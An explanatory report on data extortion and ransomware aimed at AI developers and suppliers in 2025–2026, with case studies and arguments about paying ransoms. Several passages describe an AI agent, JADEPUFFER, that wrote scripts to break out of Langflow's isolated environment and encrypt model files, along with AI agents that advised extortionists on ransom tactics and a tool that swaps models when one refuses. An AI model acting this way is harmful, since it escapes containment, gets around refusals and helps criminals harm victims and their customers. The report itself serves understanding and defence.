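# Extortion threats against AI developers and whether they should ever pay

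## How criminals extort companies over stolen data

Data extortion is the crime of copying an organisation's private files and demanding payment for not publishing or selling them. It grew out of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key needed to read them. Criminals often combine the two. Between April and June 2026 they publicly named 2,279 victims, 43% more than a year earlier, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). Manufacturers were the most common victims, as they have been for years. In 2026 extortion groups also targeted AI developers and their suppliers, and at least one of these companies reportedly paid.

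People disagree about whether an AI developer should ever pay. Some hold that every payment finances the next attack. Others think that refusing can do more harm than paying, especially to the people whose records the thieves hold. Some governments want to ban payment. Unlike a hospital or a car-parts maker, an AI developer may also have a model that could help people do serious damage if anyone could download it. All of these arguments depend on how the crime works, who takes part in it and what the victim's money buys.

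### From locking files to copying them

A company that can restore its encrypted files from a backup has little reason to buy the decryption key. Tom Meurs, a Dutch police officer who wrote a doctoral thesis on ransomware, found that organisations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay, according to the University of Twente's *Ransomware*.

Attackers responded by stealing a copy of the data before encrypting it. In this scheme, called double extortion, the victim faces both a locked network and a threat to publish the data. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of one of the most active ransomware groups, points out that the threat to publish remains even if the victim restores every file. The attacker still has a copy, and publishing it can lead to lawsuits and fines or let a competitor read the victim's product plans.

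Many groups then stopped encrypting data and only stole it. GuidePoint Security attributes this largely to logistics, since a group that only steals has no encryption software to maintain or keys to manage, and is harder to detect. *Out of the Crypt*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, Unit 42, adds a legal cause. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and American rules give listed companies four days to disclose a serious incident. Thieves use these deadlines to hurry victims into a deal before the victims know what was taken.

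Theft without encryption is now common but has not replaced encryption, and estimates of its share depend on whose cases are counted. Unit 42 found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases it handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in the four years before. The insurer Resilience's *The 65% shift that proves ransomware as we know it is dead* puts theft without encryption at 57.6% of its 2025 extortion claims, both together at 29.4% and encryption alone at 13%. Yet in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey, the share of attacks that succeeded in encrypting data rose from 50% to 56%. The samples differ, and Unit 42 probably sees more locked networks than an insurer does because companies call it in for emergencies. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups for victims, expects a partial return to encryption because theft alone no longer pays well, according to SecurityWeek's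 *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*.

### One extortion, in order

The attack on Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, shows the usual stages, though most of the details come from the attackers. The group, which calls itself FulcrumSec, steals data and has never been seen to encrypt any. It says it got into the company's network in March 2026 and spent more than two months copying 1.3 terabytes.

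After stealing data, thieves normally show the victim a sample or a file listing, since a company will not pay for data it doubts they have. FulcrumSec had a list of more than 700,000 files. It contacted Novo Nordisk privately and demanded $25 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that their correspondence began on 1 June.

Most groups set a short deadline. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, compares this to the pressure tactics of ordinary sales campaigns. Victims often hear that the price will double after 48 hours, but experienced negotiators know that groups rarely carry out this threat.

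Novo Nordisk talked to the thieves, FulcrumSec, until 11 June, when it announced unauthorised access to "a limited number of internal IT systems" (Novo Nordisk, 2026). FulcrumSec complained that the company then went silent, having strung the group along while it prepared the announcement. The group said the talks had lasted "several weeks", which is hard to reconcile with a correspondence that began ten days before the announcement. According to Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom*, the group then offered to hold back the personal details of tens of thousands of Danish doctors and others if the company would at least give a final answer, and the company's answer was no.

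Within days, FulcrumSec posted 264 gigabytes on its leak site, a web page where an extortion group names victims and publishes or auctions their data. It held back most of the AI material and said it was "exploring private sales" of other parts. It later released 30 AI models and 70 datasets, according to Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*. Releasing data in stages leaves the thieves with something still to sell. Reuters could not verify the first batch of files when it appeared, and Novo Nordisk has confirmed far less than FulcrumSec claims.

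Other groups use the listing itself to put more pressure on victims. Medusa, a ransomware group, posts its prices publicly. *STINER* (2026), a paper on extracting threat intelligence from social media, reports that Medusa's median demand in early 2025 was $320,000 and its highest $4 million, and that the services it sold ranged from a longer deadline to a guarantee of deletion. World Leaks, which rents its facilities to other criminals, gives journalists 24 hours' early access to stolen files, according to Darktrace's *When reality diverges from the playbook*. Unit 42 has seen groups flood a victim's website with traffic, tip off the press, and make false emergency calls that send armed police to employees' homes or offices.

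If the victim pays before publication, the listing normally never appears. Leak-site counts, including the 2,279 victims above, therefore miss many of the companies that paid. This kind of payment, called a suppression payment, buys only a promise to delete the stolen data and keep it private.

### Who does what

Several businesses are usually behind the single name on a ransom note. The NCSC white paper describes access brokers, who collect ways into company networks, check which companies are rich, and sell the access for thousands of dollars. Affiliates buy access or find their own, then steal data and sometimes encrypt it. A service group lends them its name, software, negotiation chat and leak site for a share of the ransom. The NCSC says this share was once about 45% and that competition has pushed it down. A newer group called TITAN advertises a 10% share, according to Cyber Security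 News (2026). Launderers then turn the ransom from cryptocurrency into spendable money.

Different criminal groups can handle the theft and the extortion. A group called TeamPCP specialises in tampering with widely used software tools and stealing passwords and access keys from whoever installs them. It had no ransom business of its own, so it partnered with LAPSUS$, an extortion group, and used the LAPSUS$ leak site to pressure victims. This means that the people who promise a paying company that they will delete its files may not be the people who took them. When an affiliate attacked Britain's Royal Mail with LockBit's software, the LockBit group first denied involvement, and changed its story only after it worked out which affiliate was responsible.

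The victim's side includes lawyers, incident-response firms (specialists who investigate a breach and repair the damage), professional negotiators and often an insurer. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analysed 481 ransomware attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, most of them from police files. Victims with an incident-response firm were more likely to negotiate and more likely to get a discount. Insurance did not make payment more likely, but insured victims got smaller discounts. Meurs had earlier found that among victims who paid, the insured paid 2.8 times as much on average. One reason may be that intruders look for the insurance policy. According to TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*, searching for insurance documents is among the first things they do inside a network.

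### How the demand is set

Until about 2016, most ransomware demands were small and fixed. Criminals then learned to bargain. Victims who face a high opening demand followed by a large discount pay more often than victims who face a low price with no haggling, a pattern Meurs and colleagues call a paradox.

Researchers explain who ends up paying mostly by selection. Criminals set a flat price for small victims they attack in bulk, and bargain only with those worth the effort. At each step some victims drop out, by not replying or by restoring from backups, and those who remain are the ones with the money and a reason to pay. Anchoring may also play a part, since half of an outrageous sum can feel like a fair deal. But the size of the discount made no difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the negotiation. In 237 negotiation transcripts, no chat of ten messages or fewer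 ended in payment, while 45% of those with more than a hundred did. All of these were ransomware cases, so the figures may apply only loosely to theft without encryption.

Criminals have usually set their opening demand crudely, by looking up a company's revenue in a commercial database such as ZoomInfo or Crunchbase and asking for what a company of that size might afford. In 2026 several security firms reported groups using AI to improve on this method. GuidePoint Security described a negotiation in which FulcrumSec sent the victim a step-by-step explanation of how to link its customers' identities across several databases, and used it to justify the demand. GuidePoint inferred that the group had used a language model because the work seemed too fast and precise for the group's own abilities.

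Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reported an Israeli case in which Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large company and had an AI agent study its finances. The agent settled on a demand of $500,000. When the company replied that its experts put the usual payment at $60,000 to $80,000, the hackers gave that reply to the agent, which advised them to present the payment as a kind of insurance. Самусенко (2026), in the Russian newspaper article *ИИ-вымогатели*, relays an advertising claim by the group TITAN that its software sorts up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the most that the victim can certainly pay. Nobody has verified this claim, and TITAN has good reason to exaggerate because it is trying to recruit partners.

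Sums like these depend on what the victim can afford and what publication would cost it. Harm to other people affects the sum only to the extent that the company would be liable for it or cares about it. These accounts do not show that AI has raised what victims pay. Novo Nordisk refused to pay, and according to NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026), it is not known whether the hackers got any money from the Israeli company.

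### What an AI developer holds

An AI developer has the payroll files and contracts that any company has, but its most distinctive data is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or the filters on its own service. Criminals can't threaten a developer of open-weight models over weights it has already published for anyone to download, but a developer that sells access to a secret model can lose much of its advantage in a single file transfer.

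Source code includes the programs that train and run the models, and may reveal methods that competitors would otherwise have to discover. Training data may be expensive to assemble, contain personal information, or show that the developer used material without the right to do so, so publishing it could lead to lawsuits. Customer data includes account records, uploaded documents and chatbot conversations, some of them very private. Leaking it exposes people who don't decide whether the developer pays.

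Stolen credentials (passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to reach an AI service) differ from other stolen data because the company can cancel them. Until it does, the thieves can use them to get into other systems. The tools that TeamPCP tampered with included LiteLLM, which connects software to language models, and the group stole data that included keys to such models. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) recounts FulcrumSec's boast that it used a victim's own OpenAI key to pay for ChatGPT to summarise the data stolen from that victim.

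Thieves find it harder to price models than customer records. Trained models and datasets made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes taken from Novo Nordisk, and FulcrumSec admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads".

### Destroying, publishing and demands for something other than money

When criminals threaten to destroy a company's files or leave them locked for good, the company stands to lose the use of its own data. Before paying, it can test whether the criminals are able to decrypt the files. In one transcript, the ransomware group Akira offered to decrypt two or three sample files for free. Once the key works, the transaction is over. But JADEPUFFER, a 2026 attack run entirely by an AI model, encrypted files without saving the key anywhere, so no payment could have brought them back. A developer with spare copies of its weights has little to fear from this kind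 of threat.

A thief can prove that he has a company's data but not that he has deleted every copy, so he can threaten to publish it again for as long as the company wants it kept secret. Criminals choose between encrypting systems and only stealing data according to the target. The NCSC has seen them encrypt the systems of logistics firms, which cannot operate without them, but only steal data from healthcare providers, whose weak point is patients' privacy.

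Extortionists may also want something other than money. In 2015 hackers calling themselves the Impact Team threatened to publish the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, unless its owner closed the site. The owner refused, and they published the records. Someone who held an AI developer's files could demand that it withdraw a product, drop a customer or stop a line of research. Such a demand is harder to bargain down than a ransom because it is hard to meet in part. A law against paying ransoms would also not cover it, since the company would not be paying anything.

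## Extortion of AI developers up to December 2026

In an early case from February 2022, LAPSUS$ claimed to have copied a terabyte of data from Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. It tried to sell the data back to Nvidia for an undisclosed sum, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. It also told Nvidia to remove a limiter that slowed some of its graphics cards when their owners mined cryptocurrency, and threatened to publish a way around the limiter. The threat to publish a workaround was weak, because it would have hurt Nvidia little more than removing the limiter.

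Nvidia said it was investigating an incident and had nothing to add. The hackers then claimed that Nvidia had broken into their machines and encrypted the stolen files. Outlets including Wccftech (*NVIDIA Fires Back at Hackers By Encrypting 1 TB Stolen Data*) reported the story, but the hackers were its only source. Even a successful counterattack would have helped Nvidia only if the hackers had no other copy.

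### Mercor, March to June 2026

Mercor, a startup worth $10 billion, hires experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours of finding it.

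Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated 25 June, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The company also wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", which is hard to reconcile with access that may have lasted almost a week.

Almost everything else known about the theft comes from LAPSUS$, which claimed Mercor as a victim on its leak site. The group posted samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal ticketing records and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It claimed to have as much as four terabytes. VPN Central's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* gives the group's breakdown as 939 gigabytes of source code, 211 gigabytes of database records and about three terabytes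 of stored files. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported the claim as only "hundreds of gigabytes". Mercor has not confirmed either figure and did not answer reporters' questions about the group's claims. It is unclear how LAPSUS$ got the data, though its partnership with TeamPCP would explain it.

The files put several groups at risk. Mercor checks its experts' identities and holds their biometric data, which they cannot change as they would a password. Nolan also relayed unconfirmed reports that the thieves had datasets belonging to Mercor's customers and details of those customers' secret AI projects.

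The claim that Mercor paid a ransom is unconfirmed and comes from one anonymous source. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, reported in its newsletter that "a person familiar with the situation" had said Mercor paid what the hackers asked for. CAIS gave no amount and added that the hackers might still release or sell the data. Mercor's letter to contractors mentions neither a demand nor a payment, but this proves little, since companies write such letters to tell people what they lost and how to protect themselves.

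CAIS also wrote that the hackers had auctioned Mercor's data. If the auction took place before Mercor paid, someone else may already have had a copy, in which case the payment would have achieved very little.

Whether or not Mercor paid, it had to deal with the usual consequences of a breach. It offered contractors two years of free credit monitoring. On 21 April two law firms filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, according to *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, one of the firms. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an entry in a database that uses AI to write its summaries, reports at least seven such suits. Besides objecting to the theft, the plaintiffs accuse Mercor of improperly collecting and sharing workers' data and of monitoring them, and the exposed data included screenshots of their computers.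 A promise from the thieves to delete the files could not have settled those complaints.

Nolan suggested Mercor might be the first of many victims, because TeamPCP had announced it would pass companies hit by its tampering on to ransomware and extortion groups. In a similar case in 2023, the ransomware group Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to break into hundreds of organisations at once. The breaches affected nearly 100 million people, and the extortion attempts went on for months.

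### Mistral, May 2026

TeamPCP used a similar method against Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models. The group added malware to TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces that developers download more than 177 million times a week. The malware stole developers' passwords and the keys to their cloud accounts.

The group then offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, roughly five gigabytes, for sale. It said they contained the code that Mistral used to train, fine-tune, test and run its models, including some for future projects. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked for about $25,000, said the price was negotiable and promised to sell to only one buyer. It invited Mistral to be that buyer and threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week.

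Mistral confirmed that the criminals had got into a system it uses to manage code and briefly contaminated some of its SDK packages, which customers use to connect to its services. It said the affected data was not part of its core code, and that the attack had not reached its hosted services, user data or research environments.

Both sides therefore agree that there was a breach, but disagree about how much the files were worth. The $25,000 price seems to support Mistral's account. FulcrumSec asked Novo Nordisk for a thousand times as much, and a thief who had a leading developer's training methods would presumably want more. But TeamPCP may have wanted a quick sale or not known what it had. Five gigabytes is far too little for the weights of a large model, though plenty for source code.

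This offer differed from an ordinary ransom demand because Mistral had to compete with other buyers. If Mistral had bought the files, it would still have relied on TeamPCP's word that nobody else would get them. Mistral could easily have afforded the price, so money did not determine its decision.

### JADEPUFFER's second attack, July 2026

The thieves in these cases copied data. In July, JADEPUFFER, the attacker whose first campaign was run entirely by an AI model, returned to encrypt AI models instead. Researchers at the security company Sysdig found that it had gone back to the same server, which ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. There it launched ENCFORGE, a program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including the common formats for model weights and training data (Mascellino, 2026, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*).

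JADEPUFFER got in through a flaw that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed in May 2025 as actively exploited. When its first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, the AI agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, until one worked. That script let it break out of Langflow's isolated environment and encrypt files on the host machine.

Whether a victim can get such files back by paying depends on what happens to the key. ENCFORGE uses a standard cipher called AES-256, which works with a single secret key. From this key it produces a long stream of seemingly random bits and combines them with the bits of the file:

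encrypted file = original file ⊕ key stream

The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of the file flips wherever the key stream has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the file, so anyone with the key can decrypt it. Without the key, a victim would have to guess among 2^256 possible keys, a 78-digit number.

Ransomware normally creates this key on the victim's machine and then locks it with the attacker's public key. The victim pays for the matching private key, which is the only key that can unlock it. JADEPUFFER saved no file key in its first campaign, so its operators had nothing to unlock or sell.

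ENCFORGE appears to correct this. It includes an RSA-2048 key exchange, a standard method for encrypting one key with another, so its operators may be able to decrypt the files if they hold the private key. Mascellino, following Sysdig, described the program as built to destroy models, but its design also fits ordinary ransomware.

Backups help less with models than with office files, because a developer's last clean copy of a model may be weeks or months old. Sysdig estimated that redoing the lost training would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model in computing and engineers' time. If the training data was on the same machine, the victim has to reconstruct that first. The cost of rebuilding limits what the attackers' key is worth. If rebuilding a model would cost $300,000 and the victim sees a 50% chance that the key works, paying more than $150,000 would make no sense, even for a victim that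 cared only about its own costs.

Sysdig found no leak site and no way for the program to copy data, so JADEPUFFER had nothing to publish. A victim that refused to pay would lose its own work without exposing its customers.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Its investigators later attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group that attacks companies for money. The group had taken account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" ("secrets" here means credentials), according to a company statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second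 Hack in Weeks* (2026).

A second breach followed within three weeks. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines, and the next day they used it to reach the company's development computers. They got into internal data, invoices, payment records and more datasets. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not named anyone responsible.

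Fireworks called in investigators from Unit 42 and told the police and the affected customers. One affected customer was Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort data for a feature about customers' use of AI. Notion first heard of the incident on 2 November and cut its connection to Fireworks. It learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have reached its customers' data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

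Neither Greig nor Claims Journal mentions a ransom demand. On this evidence, Fireworks was the victim of theft, not data extortion, though the main facts come from the company itself.

Thieves can make money from an AI company's data without demanding a ransom. Fireworks said its breaches were part of a wider series that Google had described as "LLMJacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to language models and use it or sell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Cancelling the stolen keys stops this abuse, but the thieves still have any datasets and unfinished models they have already copied.

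### Nvidia, November and December 2026

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its leak site. The page showed the company's logo, its revenue, an address for encrypted chat and a countdown with about 238 hours left, but no price. The group promised details "soon" in the space where a listing would normally describe the stolen files. It posted no samples and did not say what it had taken or when, as Matthews reported in *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (2026).

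The Gentlemen has claimed 1,123 victims in 95 countries since July 2025. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news site Cybernews, said the group has a record of exaggerating, naming the wrong victim and reusing old stolen data. Nazarovas expected either misattributed data or "a small, relatively inconsequential breach".

Nvidia said on 19 November that an outside partner might have suffered a breach, but that it had seen no sign of intruders in its own systems. The company was still investigating on 23 November, according to *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

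Velasco's *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 November. It is not clear what The Gentlemen did when it passed. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026), published six days later, mentions the listing but no release of files. If the group released nothing, it may never have had any data, but it may also have been paid or found a private buyer.

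A second group, INC Ransom, listed Nvidia on 3 December and gave more evidence than the first. It claimed 650 gigabytes of files from projects between 2019 and 2026, and posted 25 images of documents, some marked "NVIDIA Confidential". *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026) lists the claimed contents, including design files, firmware, data centre plans and details of joint projects with Oracle and Meta. The files are also said to cover Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current platform for training large AI models. INC Ransom gave Nvidia 21 days to respond, which puts the deadline around Christmas Eve. It has not made its price public.

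The group also published more than ten phone numbers that it said belonged to Nvidia executives and staff. InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026) reports the group's complaint that it had tried to contact some of the company's people and most showed no interest in talking. The group may have posted the numbers to put pressure on them.

Rasa Jurgutytė, another Cybernews researcher, examined the samples and found data-centre configurations, component comparisons and references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier. Jurgutytė warned that criminals could use such files to attack the supply chain or sell counterfeit parts. The Ingrasys references would fit a theft from a supplier, but INC Ransom insists that its theft is separate from the earlier incidents that seem to have involved a partner. Nobody has independently confirmed that the files are genuine, and Nvidia had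 not specifically addressed the claim by 4 December.

### Whom the criminals hit

Among the companies named here, only Mistral is mainly a developer of AI models. The others supply developers with training data, computing or chips. Criminals often got in through something that many companies share, such as a popular free tool or a cloud provider. This suits attackers who break into many companies and decide afterwards which victims to pursue. Even a developer with well-guarded systems can lose secrets it has entrusted to a less careful supplier.

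When that happens, others besides the company that receives the demand have something to lose. Mercor had to decide how to respond to LAPSUS$, but its contractors' identity records and its customers' research plans were also at stake. Customers may not learn of a breach in time to object to a settlement. Notion heard about the second Fireworks breach nine days after it happened, and would have had no say in a quick settlement if the thieves had asked for one.

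The thieves in these cases did not claim to hold the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The closest were customers' unfinished models at Fireworks and the drug-research models that FulcrumSec took from Novo Nordisk. ENCFORGE can lock a developer's weights, but its operators have no copy to release.

These are also only the cases that became public, so quiet settlements are probably missing. Even Mercor's reported payment is known only because someone spoke anonymously.

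## The argument for never paying

Police and security agencies advise victims not to pay. The FBI "does not support paying a ransom", because payment does not guarantee that victims will recover their data and encourages criminals to attack more victims. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, warned business leaders in a 2022 leaflet that if they pay, they may not get their data back, their systems will still be infected, the money will go to criminals, and they are more likely to be attacked again. In 2023 the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that cooperate against ransomware, issued a joint statement that strongly discouraged anyone from paying. Its *CRI guidance for organisations during ransomware incidents* (2024) describes ransoms as fuel for the criminals' business model.

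This is advice, and the agencies that give it allow for exceptions. In a leaflet, the FBI accepts that when a business cannot function, its executives "will evaluate all options". The NCSC and British insurers wrote *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*, which aims to reduce the number of ransoms and the size of those that victims choose to pay. Before it appeared, the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, criticised the British government's "black-and-white position" on payment, arguing that it had not helped the response to attacks, according to The Record. Felicity Oswald, then head of the NCSC, said the agency still "does not encourage, endorse or condone paying ransoms".

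The FBI's exception is for businesses that cannot function. A hospital with locked systems may be in that position, but a company can keep operating if thieves have only copied its files. By the FBI's reasoning, the case against paying is stronger for data extortion than for the encryption attacks that most of this advice was written about.

Some companies go further than the officials and adopt a refusal policy, deciding before any attack never to pay, whatever the threat. Masatoshi Kumagai, founder of the Japanese internet company GMO, said in a November 2026 speech that he would never pay criminals, because money is their main aim and he would do nothing to encourage them (林, 2026, *GMO熊谷代表、涙の謝罪会見でも“熊谷節”さく裂*).

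### What a payment does

A ransom gives criminals money to buy access to the next company, and it shows other people that extortion is profitable. Both effects occur even if the thieves keep their word. A gang known for deleting stolen files once it is paid can do more harm, because its next victim has more reason to pay.

Kumagai thinks AI has made this worse. He described an attack tool that switches to another AI model when the first refuses to help, and said a high-school student with a little knowledge could use it. If he is right, ransoms tempt many more people than they did when attacks took rare skills. But cheap attacks also weaken the argument for refusing to pay, because an attacker who spends almost nothing can profit even if very few victims pay.

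One objection is that a single company's ransom makes little difference to a worldwide crime, while publication of stolen data could seriously harm that company's customers. Defenders of refusal reply that every victim can reason this way, and that the crime survives because many do.

Officials also warn that paying marks a company as willing to pay. A 2022 advisory by American, British and Australian agencies, quoted in BCLP's *Ransomware why paying up earns no credit*, says that payment may encourage criminals to "re-target the same organization". This is plausible, but some repeat attacks have another explanation. The UK government (2023) described victims who paid and recovered their files, only for a different attacker to get in through the same flaw. The second attacker may not have known about the payment, and a victim that refused to pay but left the flaw open would have run the same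 risk.

A victim who pays to keep stolen data private also gets only a promise, which thieves have sometimes broken. According to TechRadar's *Cybersecurity watchdog asks lawyers for help in the fight against ransomware*, the British data protection regulator told lawyers in a joint letter with the NCSC that it does not think paying criminals reduces the risk to the people whose data they stole, and that payment will not reduce its penalties. Finally, a victim rarely knows who will receive the money, and OFSI, the British sanctions office, can fine the victim if the recipient is under sanctions.

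The thieves' worthless promise, the repeat attacks and the fines all give a company self-interested reasons to refuse. These reasons are much weaker if the company knows who the thieves are and has good grounds to trust them. Paying would still harm future victims, but a company could accept that argument and put its own customers first anyway. A company that says it will never pay must believe either that the promise is always close to worthless or that it owes more to strangers than to the people whose data it lost.

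### Coinbase, May 2025

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, received an email demanding $20 million in Bitcoin. The senders had bribed overseas customer-service agents to copy customers' account data. Four days later Coinbase publicly refused to pay. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the ransom note in a video, as Pandagle (2025) reported in *Coinbase CEO Responds with, “No, We are Not Going to Pay”*.

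In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase offered the same $20 million the attackers had demanded as a reward, payable only for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The offer may also have made the criminals trust each other less, since the bribed agents and anyone else who knew about the scheme could now make money by informing.

The agents had taken no passwords or private keys, the codes that control a customer's cryptocurrency. But the attackers planned to use the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Coinbase Offers $20m Bounty to Take Down Cybercrime Ring Behind Hack*. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money to the attackers. It said the breach affected less than 1% of its monthly traders, which Fortune (2025) calculated to be fewer than 80,000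 people.

Coinbase estimated that repairs and reimbursements would cost between $180 million and $400 million, or 9 to 20 times the ransom. It would have had to repair its systems and repay customers who had already lost money whether or not it paid the thieves, so the estimate does not measure the cost of refusing.

Even so, the estimate makes the refusal harder to justify on financial grounds. If paying had reduced the bill by more than about 5% to 11%, it would have saved Coinbase more than the $20 million ransom. Coinbase may well have doubted that paying would save that much, since people who hold a list of cryptocurrency owners can go on defrauding them after collecting a ransom, or sell the list to someone who will. If so, the refusal made financial sense because the attackers' promise was nearly worthless. Otherwise, Coinbase accepted a loss to avoid funding them.

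### Grafana Labs, May 2026

Grafana Labs makes open-source software for monitoring computer systems, so anyone can read most of its code. In May 2026, hackers used a stolen access token to get into the service where Grafana develops that code. They copied a codebase and threatened to release it unless the company paid. Grafana refused, citing the FBI's advice. The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* reports that other outlets identified the group as CoinbaseCartel, a data extortion gang that first appeared in September 2025.

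Grafana said the token gave no access to customer records, customer systems or financial data. It cancelled the token and tightened its security. Refusing to pay did no known harm to customers.

The Next Web called the threat "performative", on the grounds that the code was already public. This is probably mostly right, but Grafana has not disclosed which files the hackers copied, and a company that publishes most of its code may keep some private. The Next Web suggested that the gang made the demand because some victims pay even when the thieves have nothing damaging. If so, a payment would have rewarded an empty threat and encouraged more.

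### The Grand Theft Auto VI leaks, August 2026

A company can refuse to pay only if someone asks it for money, and it is not clear that anyone did in the Grand Theft Auto VI leaks. In August 2026 someone using the name CyberLeek began publishing footage from the video game, which was due out in November. The publisher had planned to show important parts of the game a week later. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) classed the leaks as data extortion, but it describes CyberLeek trying to make money from the audience, by launching a cryptocurrency token, putting a link to buy it on the stolen footage and offering to sell advertising space on future leaks.

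CyberLeek also published a manifesto against the decision not to sell the game on disc. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, thought the leaker's money-making was better evidence of the real motive.

The publisher, Take-Two, had not commented publicly by 24 August. It asked a federal court to order Discord, Google, Microsoft and X to help identify the leaker, and judges approved every request except the one against Google. By then CyberLeek's websites were offline. Kapko suggested that the court orders may have scared the leaker off.

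Analysts had expected the game to earn $3.3 billion to $5.2 billion by the end of its launch week, and Kaiser said the surprise was the thing most worth protecting so close to a launch. An AI developer with an unreleased model could be in a similar position. A refusal policy would not deter someone like CyberLeek, who can make money from the leak itself. The policy removes one possible buyer, but the thief can still sell to the public, to a competitor or, as TeamPCP tried to do with Mistral's code, to whoever pays first.

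### GMO Internet, October 2026

GMO rents out servers on which customers run automated currency-trading programs. Intruders had been inside the service, called Onamae.com Desktop Cloud, for more than two months before GMO noticed, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *GMO boss weeps, vows no ransom as hack went undetected* (2026). GMO began investigating after customers' enquiries on 19 October, and two days later it began shutting down every server. By its count, the attack might have affected 26,739 servers.

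Some customers had stored the logins for their trading accounts on these servers. FinWave Japan's *GMOインターネットグループ、「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」で不正アクセス 26,739件のサーバーに影響の可能性* (2026) shows that by 22 October GMO was warning that the intruders might already have used those logins. Customers found trades they did not remember making, and several told Japanese reporters that they had lost huge amounts of money.

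GMO refused to pay, reasoning that payment would not guarantee that the attackers deleted the data or stopped misusing it, according to CBINEWS's *日本云桌面服务遭入侵，GMO拒付5000万美元赎金并请求封禁自家入口* (2026). Accounts of the amount demanded differ. The attackers' public statement asked for $1 million, according to 三村 (2026), in *GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」へのサイバー攻撃でハッカーが犯行声明*. *GMO Internet Chief Admits Security Flaws over Unauthorized Access* (2026) reports that GMO put the figure at $50 million on 26 October. The next day GMO told the broadcaster NHK that it would not pay $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* (2026). The attackers may have lowered their price, or the larger sum may have come from a separate private message.

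The attackers then threatened to release more data at noon every day. On 27 October they published personal information that appeared to belong to one GMO customer. GMO said the attackers' site went down early the next morning, although a security company official said parts of it still worked. *(Update) GMO Internet Confirms Shutdown of Hackers' Website* (2026) reports that nothing new had appeared by noon on the 28th.

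GMO also offered a reward of up to 158 million yen (about $1 million) for information about the attackers. This was roughly what the attackers had publicly demanded, so GMO was in effect copying Coinbase.

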